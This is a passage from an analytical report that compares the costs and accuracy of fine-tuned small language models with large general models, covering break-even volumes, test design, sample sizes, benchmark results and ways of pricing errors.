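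Brom and Weigang published an audit in October 2026, since revised, that measured the number of labels directly. It compared two systems, Jev and Laya, that choose from a list of options supplied with each question instead of writing text. Jev is billed by the token. Laya is free to download, and the version Brom and Weigang fine-tuned has 322 million parameters, which makes it small enough to answer in about 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

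The main test used Portuguese requests to a voice assistant, and each system had to pick the user's intention from five options. Jev was right 94.7% of the time and Laya, before any fine-tuning, 73.1%. After fine-tuning on 4,000 labelled examples, Laya matched Jev to within the two percentage points that Brom and Weigang allowed. With all 11,274 examples it was 1.5 points more accurate. Training on the 4,000 took 17 seconds on an RTX 5090, which costs a third of a cent at the rental price above.

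The number of labels Laya needed to match Jev varied widely across four other tasks. It needed 8,000 to sort news headlines, but only 250 each to classify financial tweets and to tell fake Portuguese news from real. It never matched Jev at rating the truth of political claims, where both were wrong about two-thirds of the time. The two low figures are partly due to Jev's low scores of about 72% on those tasks. The fake news result also depended on punctuation, and Laya's accuracy fell by 34 points when Brom and Weigang removed it. Most of these counts are below the range that Belcak and colleagues suggest, but choosing from a short list is easier to learn than writing an answer.

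The audit gives a simple formula for the number of decisions after which the labels have paid for themselves:

**N\* = number of labels × price per label ÷ price per decision**

Jev charges about $0.016 per thousand decisions. At an illustrative 5 cents a label, 4,000 labels cost $200, and N\*, the break-even volume, is about 12 million decisions. At 50 cents a label, it is 124 million. Brom and Weigang conclude that below tens of millions of decisions, price hardly affects the choice. The choice depends instead on accuracy, whether the data may leave the building and whether each decision needs an audit trail.

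That conclusion holds for a very cheap service. The next table applies the formula to the example job, with labels at 30 cents and the fees of three general models.

| Model replaced | Fee per document | 4,000 labels ($1,200) | 10,000 labels ($3,000) | 100,000 labels ($30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.105 cents | 1.1 million | 2.9 million | 29 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2 cents | 29,000 | 71,000 | 710,000 |
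| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.4 cents | 14,000 | 36,000 | 360,000 |

These are minimum volumes, because the formula leaves out the cost of running the specialised model. With hosting at a 10% use rate, the model costs 0.2 cents a document. That is more than Luna costs, so replacing Luna never recovers the cost of the labels through lower running costs. When the specialised model replaces Opus 5.5, the same hosting cost raises the minimum volumes by only about 5%. An organisation that now pays for a large general model can recover the cost of the labels within tens of thousands of documents, if it has first established that a small general model makes too many mistakes.

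### Staff, monitoring and retraining

Published break-even figures usually leave out staff costs. Pan and colleagues list personnel among the operating costs, but their formula includes only hardware and electricity. Patil counts only the rent. Belcak and colleagues note that cost calculations often omit the people who set up and maintain the system, and that early industry reports describe this expense as considerable.

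Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten hours a month on updates, failures and security for the hosted model. That comes to $1,000 a month, nearly twice the rent of an RTX 5090. It adds 0.7 cents per document at 146,000 documents a month and 20 cents at 5,000. Opus 5.5 would process those 5,000 documents for $210, so at that volume the maintenance alone would cost more than hosting could save in fees.

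Monitoring means regularly checking a sample of the model's answers to see whether its error rate has changed. Brom and Weigang calculate the smallest sample that can support a given claim. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the answers are right, a checker has to read at least 58 and find no mistakes. To show that at least 99% are right, the checker has to read at least 298 answers with no mistakes. At 30 cents an answer, checking 298 costs about $90, and checking a more comfortable sample of 1,000 costs $300. Checking 1,000 answers every month adds $3,600 a year, however many answers the model produces. Only checks that a general model wouldn't also need count towards the specialised model's fixed cost.

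Each round of retraining needs newly labelled examples. If 4,000 are enough, labelling them at 30 cents each costs $1,200, or less if routine review has already produced some of the labels. The organisation may have to retrain when its documents change or when a better general model becomes available.

Retraining may not restore accuracy quickly. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 questions whose content changed partway through, either because new topics appeared or because some categories swapped meanings. Laya answered the questions it was confident about and passed the rest to a person, with a target of 95% accuracy on its own answers. The researchers retrained it every 3,000 questions on up to 4,000 recent examples. After the change, it still missed the target in 83% of the 500-question blocks with new topics and 62% of those with swapped categories.

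Leaving the model unchanged and resetting its confidence threshold after every block worked better, cutting those figures to 37% and 21%. But people had to read more questions, 302 of every 1,000 in the first case and 572 in the second. At 30 cents per question read, review costs 9 to 17 cents per question averaged over all questions, several hundred times the per-document cost of an H100 at full use.

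## Comparing the error rates fairly

At $10 an error, as in the letter-sorting example, each percentage point of error rate adds an average of 10 cents per document, which is more than the whole example job costs with GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference between the two error rates, e_G and e_S, therefore decides which model costs less in many comparisons, but published studies often measure it unfairly. Some compare a small model trained on thousands of examples with a large one given only a short instruction. Others use a large model that is several generations old. An organisation can avoid both faults by running its own test.

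### The test procedure

The organisation should draw the test cases at random from recent documents and keep them out of the training examples and the prompt. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because a model may have been trained on the questions. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on real medical cases, and 84% of the models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended.

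Random sampling works poorly when the important cases are rare. If one customer call in ten breaks a rule, a sample of 200 calls contains about 20 rule-breaking ones, too few to measure reliably how many a model misses. The organisation can add more rule-breaking calls to the sample, as long as it weights the results to match their true frequency.

The general model should get the same instructions and labelled examples as the specialised one. Putting thousands of examples in a prompt would be very expensive, but software can pick the few that most resemble each document. The prompt should also get as much effort as the fine-tuning. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models without these steps. Three fine-tuned models classified 73% to 80% of 2,000 conflict events correctly, while the best commercial general model, which had no examples, classified 66% correctly. According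 to the paper, examples and careful prompting would probably have raised the general models' scores.

Both models in a comparison should be current. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart (2026) sorted survey comments into 16 topics using a small fine-tuned classifier and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The classifier scored 96% and GPT-3.5 scored 83% on F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). The paper was posted in October 2026, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the result is little help to a buyer who could rent GPT-6 Luna. The classifier's labels cost an estimated $11,000, whereas GPT-3.5 processed the 10,000 test comments for $16.

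The people judging the answers should not know which model wrote them. For a task with one right answer, the safest method is to have people label the documents before they see any model's output. Drafted replies have no single right answer, so the organisation should shuffle the two models' drafts and remove anything that shows which model wrote them.

Errors differ in cost, but a simple count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a payment to the wrong account. The checker should sort errors into a few grades of seriousness. Yan and colleagues give each point in a medical answer a weight from −10 to 10 and reserve the extremes for details that could endanger a patient's life. The error term in the cost formula then becomes a sum, e₁P₁ + e₂P₂ + …, where each grade has its own error rate e and price P.

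The error rate should also be measured per finished task. A model that fills 18 fields on an invoice and gets each one right 99% of the time still makes a mistake on about one invoice in six.

### How many cases the test needs

A small sample can put the wrong model ahead by chance. Suppose one model makes errors on 5% of documents and the other on 7%, and each model works through its own sample. The organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The number of cases per model is then:

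**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] ÷ (e₁ − e₂)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.07, n is 7.84 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per model. At 30 cents a label, labelling both samples costs $1,320.

Running both models on the same cases at least halves that cost. Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is more accurate. The number of cases needed, n, is roughly 7.84 × d ÷ (e₁ − e₂)², where d is the share of such cases. Suppose both models fail on the same 4% of documents. The weaker one then fails alone on 3% and the stronger one on 1%, so d is 4% and the test needs about 780 cases, which cost $235. If the models' errors are unrelated, d is about 11% and the test again needs 2,200 cases, but only one set of labels.

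McNemar's test checks whether two models' error rates differ significantly, using only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) applied it to general models and their medical versions on questions about research articles. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B, differed significantly.

Some differences in error rate are so small that detecting them would cost too much. In the letter-sorting example, a gap of 0.28 percentage points would cancel the specialised model's saving in run cost, but detecting it would take about 97,500 cases per model. A test with 2,200 cases per model could miss a gap of a full percentage point.

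### Whether the larger model must win

Some people argue that no test is needed because a large model will do better than a small one of the same generation at any language task. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* sets out this view in order to answer it. The argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as their parameters, training data and computation grow. Supporters also claim that large models contain a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that helps them carry knowledge between languages and subjects, and that small models have no room for one.

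Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies leave out fine-tuning, which can make a small model as reliable as a task requires. They add that the studies use the same model design at every size, although some designs suit small models better. They also argue that small models are cheap enough to run that they can reason for longer, and that agents break work into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little.

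The fine-tuning reply is the strongest, but it concerns a different comparison. Scaling laws compare models that have had the same kind of training, so they suggest that a fine-tuned large model should beat a fine-tuned small one. They don't show whether a fine-tuned small model beats a large one that has only a prompt, which is the choice most buyers face. The reply about reasoning concerns price, since a large model can reason for longer too. The reply about simple steps applies better to agents than to a contract or a patient's history, which a model usually has to read as a whole.

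A fair comparison also uses models of the same generation. According to Belcak and colleagues, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 family, whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, keeps up with 14-billion-parameter models from its own time and 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Comparing a new small model with an old large one, or the reverse, therefore partly measures the difference in age.

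*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) measured how much a larger model helps once both models have been fine-tuned. The models had to choose, from a fixed list, the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. Going from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters within the Qwen2.5 family raised the average F1 by only 0.037, and did not raise it on general text such as news and Wikipedia. On this narrow task, the extra size helped little as long as each prompt included two worked examples.

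The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 0.83 on the general tests, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had trained on up to 200,000 examples and saw two more in each prompt, while the large models saw none and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. A version of the small model fine-tuned and tested without the prompt examples scored 0.71, only 0.02 above GPT-5.4, whereas the best 3-billion-parameter model without them still scored 0.82. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result does not mean that small models are intrinsically stronger.

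### What the same labels do for each model

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) came closer to a fair test. Neither author works for a company whose decision model they tested. They took 24 published papers, most of which had trained a model on the task's own labels, and replaced each paper's model with Jev, the commercial service that picks answers from a list. Given only instructions, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Where the published method was trained on the paper's own labels, Jev matched it on only 4 of 38 test sets.

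They then chose 13 cases in which Jev fell short, 8 of them because the shortfall was large, and supplied 500 labelled examples plus a few hundred more for validation. Software used the examples to search for better-worded questions, and it could show Jev the examples most like each input. They also used the same labels to fine-tune two kinds of model. For each approach, the table gives the median share it closed of the gap between Jev with instructions alone and the published method.

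| Approach | Cost of building | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, calibrated only | $0.04 | 23% |
| Jev, with the search for better questions | $1.66 | 72% |
| Small classifier, fine-tuned | 0.37 processor-hours | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 1.03 processor-hours | 97% |

Using the labels to improve the prompt removed nearly three-quarters of the published methods' lead. At that rate, a 14-point lead like the one Christou and Tsoumakas found would shrink to about 4 points. Fine-tuning still came out ahead. The LoRA model scored 3.7 points higher on average than Jev with the improved questions, was significantly better in 6 of the 13 cases and was significantly worse in none. (At 27 billion parameters, it is at the upper end of what studies call small.)

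Šuppa and Kopčan traced most of Jev's shortfalls to annotators' conventions that were not clear from the label names. In one set of hateful posts, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covered posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, whereas the annotators had applied it to 150. An organisation can write such rules into the prompt, but doing so for a sample of the tasks raised scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for the complete search for better questions.

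### Contracts, calls and chess

In *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the legal software company Onit tested its own model, Olava Extract, against five large ones. Each model filled 26 fields, such as governing law and renewal term, from 24 public contracts. At least two lawyers labelled each contract, for a total of 508 answers, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Olava Extract scored 0.842 on F1, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.820, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.817 and GPT-5.4 at 0.779.

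These scores imply that Olava gave about 103 wrong answers and missed about 64 right ones (one mistake can count in both totals). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave 121 wrong answers and missed 71. GPT-5.4 gave 210 and missed only 50, so it would be a better choice than Olava if a missed clause costs more than seven or eight times as much as a wrong answer. Even Olava averaged more than four wrong answers per contract, so a person would have to check every contract whichever model filled in the form.

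Olava's lead is small and uncertain. Lincoln and colleagues ran each model once and did no significance test. Olava was trained on 89,517 labels produced by a large model, while the other models got no worked examples. The contracts also came from a pool in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so few were irregular.

Olava's cost advantage depends heavily on batching. Lincoln and colleagues report that Olava costs 1.8 cents a contract, against 14.9 to 45.6 cents for the large models. That is the cost when Olava processes all 24 contracts at once; one at a time, each contract costs 14.7 cents. Both Olava figures assume one H200 processor at $4.01 an hour, although the test ran on two. Counting both processors doubles the cost to 3.6 cents in a batch and to 29 cents one at a time, and at 29 cents Olava costs more than every rival except Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cheapest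 rival, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would cost about 7.5 cents at the half-price batch rate, so Olava's advantage in a batch is about twofold, compared with eightfold on the published figures.

If Olava's accuracy lead is real, it saves more money than the lower fees do. Olava made about 0.76 fewer wrong answers per contract than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each takes a minute to correct at $36 an hour, that saves 46 cents a contract. However, the study's 24 contracts are too few to establish the lead.

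A study from PayPal has a more basic flaw. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 219 examples. The model checks transcripts of calls in which an AI agent collects debts, and fills in 18 fields on whether the agent followed the rules. They conclude that such a model can match the accuracy of leading large models, but they compared it with large models only on speed and price, not on accuracy.

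An expert checked the small model's output on 53 new transcripts and found no errors in 44 of them (83%). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 91%. One field records whether the agent logged the right outcome for the call. The model answered "Pass" in all 53 cases and was right in 48, an accuracy of 90.6%. A program that always printed "Pass" would have scored the same. The model missed all five failures, which a compliance check is meant to catch.

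The study's best result, 100% on whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI, comes from a simple rule that searches each transcript for the required phrase and overrides the model's answer. Manoharan and colleagues credit 20 extra training examples, but the score would have been the same without them.

The price comparison is out of date too. The small model costs 1.3 cents per transcript at 10,000 transcripts a day, compared with 2.5 to 5.5 cents for GPT-4o and two Claude models. GPT-6 Luna costs 0.105 cents for the example job, whose input is about six times as long as an average transcript.

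Rosenblat (2026) uses chess to argue for specialisation in *When Smaller Models Win*, an O'Reilly article. General chatbots often make illegal moves, while Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, is stronger than any human player. But Stockfish searches through possible moves, so its strength is not evidence about small language models. Rosenblat also trained a small language model with 15 million parameters on a Mac mini, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. No large model was tested on the same positions, and predicting a person's move is a different skill from playing well.

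### Tests that general models won

Medicine, law and finance all have specialised models, and in most of the 2026 tests that cover them the leading general models did better.

Yan and colleagues tested models on 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. The models worked from the question alone. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from failing to apply medical knowledge to the particular patient. The researchers work at universities and a hospital, but they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for grading, which may have helped OpenAI's models. Two doctors checked a sample of 50 cases.

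*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compared smaller models. Medical training raised the scores of two of them by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical training, had the highest average score. *Medmarks* (2026) found closer results for a medical model and a newer general one, Qwen3 30B-A3B. The general model had a slightly higher win rate on one set of tests (0.559 against 0.552) but a lower one on open-ended questions (0.413 against 0.476).

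In law, much of the evidence concerns LegalOne, a Chinese legal model with 8 billion parameters. *LegalOne* (2026), the developers' own paper, reports that the model performs about as well as much larger general models. On the open-ended questions in *LexRubric* (2026), it scored 65.14%, higher than the other legal models and several general ones but lower than the leading general models. In *ChJGBench* (2026), which tested models on generating court judgments, LegalOne was competitive in criminal cases but often did worse than Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in civil and administrative cases. One possible reason is that criminal judgments follow a more uniform pattern.

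*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two older legal models averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on the same benchmark, against 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The paper attributes their low scores to the outdated general models they were built on. Its own newly trained model scored higher than Gemini on applicable law, 0.689 to 0.644.

The finance results are clearer. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), the best finance model answered 35.7% of questions correctly. That was 5.6 percentage points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, so size cannot explain the gap. The best open general model, with 235 billion parameters, reached 53.3%. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents. Two 7-billion-parameter finance models scored substantially below the general Qwen3-8B, which reached only 40%. Fine-tuning on related tasks,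 such as answering questions and summarising, did not make models better at finding errors.

There is less evidence from coding, because most comparisons are between general models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in August for changes that span a whole code repository and Claude Opus 5 first for interface design. It adds that training a model for one family of tasks works, but that scores on the matching benchmark can exaggerate how well the gains carry over to new settings. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cites a survey of 70 small open models, which found that they increasingly match larger ones at coding and mathematics.

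Some of these results do not separate the effect of specialisation from that of size. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), for example, reports averages of 25.0% for four science models and 37.3% for 24 general models, and warns that its comparison has this limitation.

The larger difficulty is that most of the losing models had trained on a subject, such as medicine or finance, but not on the task being tested. Most of the small models that won had trained on labelled examples of that task. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) shows the effect of task training within medicine, using models that extract findings from radiology reports and mark each as present, absent or uncertain. Task training raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score for detecting findings from 18–29 points to 78–83. A trained 3-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-72B at marking the findings' status on all three test sets, by 4.0 to 9.6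 points. It beat Llama-3.3-70B by 11.2 points on reports like those in its training, but roughly tied with it on reports from another source. The two large models had one worked example each and belong to an older generation, so a current model with more examples might have closed the gap.

An organisation will therefore probably gain less from buying a ready-made medical or financial model and using it unchanged, which is likely to help little, than from fine-tuning a recent small model on its own labelled documents.

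### Which tasks favour which model

Small specialised models do best when the answer comes from a fixed list or fills a fixed form, and the organisation has at least several hundred labelled examples of that exact task. Their advantage grows when the right answer depends on unwritten habits, as with the hateful posts, or when the list of categories is long. Šuppa and Kopčan included five test sets with more than 300 possible labels, one of them with 1,154 codes for problems with medical devices. Jev, given only instructions, did not match the published method on any of the five.

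General models do best when a task takes several steps of calculation or requires weighing the details of one case. In *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave the specialised model Jev and 19 general models 13 multiple-choice tests. Jev had the best score on two tests of knowledge and reasoning but came last on mathematical word problems, 17.7 points below the median of the leading models. Even in routine extraction, the hard cases tend to need interpretation. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) found that most of the errors left in its two best small models involved reading an item in context rather than recognising an explicit mention.

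General models also suit work that is still changing. Rosenblat reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla thinks a young company should experiment with the most capable model while it works out what it needs.

Fine-tuning may not improve results on simple yes-or-no judgments. Using only instructions, Jev matched the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels. An organisation with such a task can use a cheap general model and avoid the fixed cost of fine-tuning.

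Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether instructions would be enough, so the organisation has to try them. The trial is cheap, since Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 items. If the error rate is too high, the organisation can next use labelled examples to improve the prompt, then reuse them for fine-tuning. Because it will already have paid for the labels, the savings from fine-tuning need to cover only training, hosting and upkeep.

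The value of the LoRA model's 3.7-point lead depends on how much an error costs. If the lead meant 3.7 fewer errors in every 100 documents, it would be worth 37 cents a document at $10 an error, but 0.74 cents at 20 cents an error. Ten hours a month of an engineer's time adds about the same 0.74 cents to each document at 146,000 documents a month.

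## Putting a price on errors

Error rates are of little use for comparing models until an organisation knows what an error costs. Many comparisons leave out that cost and divide the bill for running a model by the number of answers it got right. The resulting cost per correct answer can favour a model that is wrong most of the time.

### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave the measure a formal definition. For a model that costs c per attempt and is wrong a share e of the time:

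**cost-of-pass = c ÷ (1 − e)**

The formula assumes that the user repeats the question until the answer is right. If each attempt costs 2 cents and half of the attempts succeed, a right answer takes two attempts on average and costs 4 cents.

*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) reports the same ratio for a podcast production task. A model is given a quotation from a US House of Representatives debate and has to find its exact start and end times in a transcript of 2,772 sentences. The table shows five of the twelve models in the pilot test. The last column is the total cost divided by the cost per correct answer.

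| Model | Total cost | Cost per correct answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.08 | 2.6 cents | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.11 | 3.7 cents | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.19 | 4.8 cents | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.81 | 9.0 cents | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.21 | 24.5 cents | 9 |

Flash-Lite has the lowest cost per correct answer, but it found only 3 quotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each found 9. These counts match the models' scores in nine attempts at single-sentence quotations, so Flash-Lite was wrong six times and the two more expensive models made no errors. A producer who used Flash-Lite's answers unchecked would have put the wrong clip in the podcast two times out of three. Pro cost 73 cents more and avoided six errors, or about 12 cents per error avoided. However, McCammon labels the costs as totals for quotations of every length, and over all 54 attempts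 Pro was right 47 times and Flash-Lite 3.

Cost-of-pass includes the cost of trying again after a wrong answer, but not the damage the wrong answer does. If v is the cost-of-pass, c the run cost and e the error rate, the formula can be rearranged as v = c + e × v. Each error is therefore priced at v, the model's own cost of producing a right answer. A wrong clip counts as 2.6 cents if Flash-Lite picks it and 24.5 cents if GPT-4.1 does, although the harm to the podcast is the same.

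Erol and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The lowest figure without random guessing was $8.07, for OpenAI's o1 combined with a human expert who took any question they could answer more cheaply. Erol and colleagues suggest leaving out random guessers, shuffling the options to expose them, requiring several right answers in a row, or adding a penalty for each failure, which amounts to putting a price on errors.

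### When asking again does not help

Zellinger and Thomson object to the formula's assumption that a model which is right on 90% of documents has a 90% chance of being right on each one. The model may instead get the same 10% wrong on every attempt. They write that repeating the question helps somewhat, but not reliably.

Erol and colleagues partly avoid the problem by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each question, which makes it infinite where a model never succeeds. The objection applies fully to anyone who divides by average accuracy, as McCammon does. The per-question results also support the objection, because four of the six test sets had at least one question that none of the ten models could answer, so only the human expert could complete those sets.

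Business tasks show the same pattern. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 tasks such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of single attempts. It failed all 20 attempts on 11% of the tasks and succeeded in all 20 on another 11%, which would almost never happen if it had the same chance of success on every task. Claude Opus 5, the best model, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks.

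Retrying a task also requires knowing that the last attempt failed. Many of the failed attempts in this test ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so software that checks for crashes or malformed output would have counted them as finished. A second attempt also would not undo an error such as a refund to the wrong customer.

Taking the most common of several answers avoids the need to recognise failure, but it multiplies the fee. When Erol and colleagues did this with three or four answers per question, the cost-of-pass did not improve on any of the six test sets. Voting works better on jobs made of very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the cost of completing a 20-disk puzzle of 1,048,575 moves with a vote on each move, which works if the model is right more often than wrong on every step. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1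 mini had by far the lowest expected cost, although GPT-4.1 nano had a lower token price and o3-mini made fewer errors per step.

Failure can also raise the run cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. An organisation that measures c only on successful runs will therefore underestimate it. In the same study, the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, had the lowest token price but took an average of 144 minutes per task, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

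### The price-of-error method

Zellinger and Thomson replace the ratio with a sum. They give each request a reward, which is always negative because it counts only costs:

**reward = −(fee + price of delay × seconds + price of error, if the answer is wrong + price of abstention, if there is no answer)**

The best model for a job is the one with the highest average reward. Leaving out delay and abstention, the average cost per request is c + eP. A more expensive and more accurate model (1) then beats a cheaper one (2) when the price of an error exceeds:

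**P\* = (c₁ − c₂) ÷ (e₂ − e₁)**

Pricing errors changes the ranking in McCammon's main test, which used newer models and 180 attempts each. GPT-5 nano had the lowest cost per correct answer, at 0.5 cents, and was right 79.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 2.1 cents per correct answer and was right 97.2% of the time. Multiplying each cost per correct answer by the model's accuracy gives fees of about 0.4 and 2.0 cents per attempt, so P\* is 1.6 cents ÷ 0.178, or about 9 cents. At $36 an hour, that buys nine seconds of work, and fixing a misplaced clip surely takes longer. GPT-5 cost several times as much as Flash and was no more accurate, so no price of error would justify choosing it for this job.

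### Estimating the price

The simplest estimate of an error's cost is the cost of redoing the work. Zellinger and Thomson suppose that a mistake means redoing a task that takes a person five minutes, which costs $3 at $36 an hour. This assumes that someone notices every mistake, so it measures only W, the cost formula's term for correcting an error that review has caught.

Erol and colleagues apply a similar penalty when they bring in a human expert for the questions a model cannot solve. When they recalculated the experts' pay at Indian rates, small models did slightly better because their failures cost less to correct.

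For errors that escape, the cost is the average loss from a claim times the chance that an error leads to one. Zellinger and Thomson work this out for medical diagnosis, using published figures on American malpractice:

- They round the average payout in a malpractice suit to $500,000.
- Two-thirds of suits arise from a genuine medical error.
- A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years, and makes around 100,000 diagnoses in that time.
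- They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

Bayes' theorem turns these figures into the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a suit:

**(2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 = 1/1,500**

Zellinger and Thomson estimate that the average diagnostic error costs about $1,000, but their own figures give $333. They assume that one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit costing $500,000. They don't explain the difference. With their other figures unchanged, the average would reach $1,000 if doctors were wrong only once in 300 diagnoses.

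Even the $333 figure is rough. It depends most on the assumed error rate, which is also the least supported input. Zellinger and Thomson derive that rate loosely from an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price would fall to $67. The calculation also treats every claim as if it ended in a payout, which makes the price too high if courts or insurers reject some of them. It leaves out further treatment, lost reputation and any harm to patients who never sue, all of which would raise the price.

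The same steps work for ordinary paperwork. Suppose an organisation fails to recover the money from one in 50 wrongly paid invoices, and loses an average of $600 each time. The expected loss is $12 per wrongly paid invoice, plus a share of the staff time spent recovering the money from the other 49.

An organisation rarely knows P exactly, but it may not need to. Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best model across a range of prices, because one model is often best over most of the range. If P is certainly above $1 and P\* is 9 cents, a more precise estimate would not change the choice of model. If P\* falls inside the range, the average of the plausible prices, weighted by probability, is enough to choose a single model, because total cost rises linearly with P. For example, a 90% chance that an error costs $100 and a 10% chance that it costs $2,000 give an average of $290.

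When a model is allowed to decline questions, the price assigned to an unanswered question can matter as much as the price of an error. *UtilityBench* (2026) scored the same set of answers while varying the cost of leaving a question unresolved. Small changes around the default price barely altered the ranking, but at much higher prices GPT-5.6 Sol did better relative to more cautious models. A cautious model suits an organisation with staff free to handle the questions it declines, but an organisation with an overloaded support desk may do better with a model that answers more often and is sometimes wrong.

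### The experiment on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson tested their method on the 500 hardest questions in their sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. Using June 2025 prices, they compared three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three that do not (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

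The paper gives two thresholds for the cost per error above which reasoning models are worth their higher price. The abstract, introduction and conclusion put it at 1 cent, while the detailed results put it at 20 cents. The 20-cent figure compares the average of the three reasoning models with the average of the other three. Zellinger and Thomson do not explain the lower figure, but it could come from comparing the best-value model in each group. Qwen3 cost $0.88 per million output tokens, against $8 for o3 and R1, so the average makes reasoning look much more expensive than it has to be. If Qwen3 wrote 5,000 tokens per answer and Llama 3.3 wrote 1,000 at $0.90 per million, and Qwen3's error rate were 30 percentage points lower, the threshold would be about 1 cent.

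The difference hardly matters for work that people would otherwise do. With a threshold of 20 cents an error, if a mistake takes five minutes to fix, the reasoning model is worth using once the worker earns more than $2.40 an hour. Waiting time changes the result much more. When delay costs up to $5 a minute, reasoning models are generally the better choice only if an error costs more than $10. When delay costs $10 a minute, the threshold is $100 an error in the paper's detailed results but $10 in its introduction.

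No model in the experiment was specialised, so the result concerns stronger and weaker general models. It does not even show that larger models are better value. Llama 3.1 405B has more parameters than Qwen3 235B and did much worse, and it also did worse than its 70-billion-parameter sibling. The recommendation to use "the most powerful available" model therefore amounts to advice to pay for accuracy. (A second experiment, on cascades, found that a single large model usually beat a pair once an error cost more than 10 cents.)

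The questions also limit the result. They came from the benchmark's public training set, so the models may have seen some of them before. The gap in accuracy between reasoning and other models may also be smaller on routine paperwork than on hard mathematics.

### A diagnosis model that saves $56

In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) argue for using a small specialised model in medicine. They work for John Snow Labs, which develops the model. Their system uses a medical model with 7 billion parameters to extract the facts of a case, search the medical literature, list about four possible diagnoses, compare them using quotations from the patient's record, and pick one. They report a cost of 0.72 cents a case, compared with 1.28 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

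For a clinic with 10,000 cases a year, the small model saves $56 in run costs compared with Gemini and $38 compared with Claude. (A caption in the paper gives $280–560 for the same volume, which contradicts the paper's annual totals of $72 for the small model, $128 for Gemini and $110 for Claude.) At $333 an error, one extra misdiagnosis costs almost six times the larger saving, so one extra error in 60,000 cases would cancel the small model's advantage in run cost.

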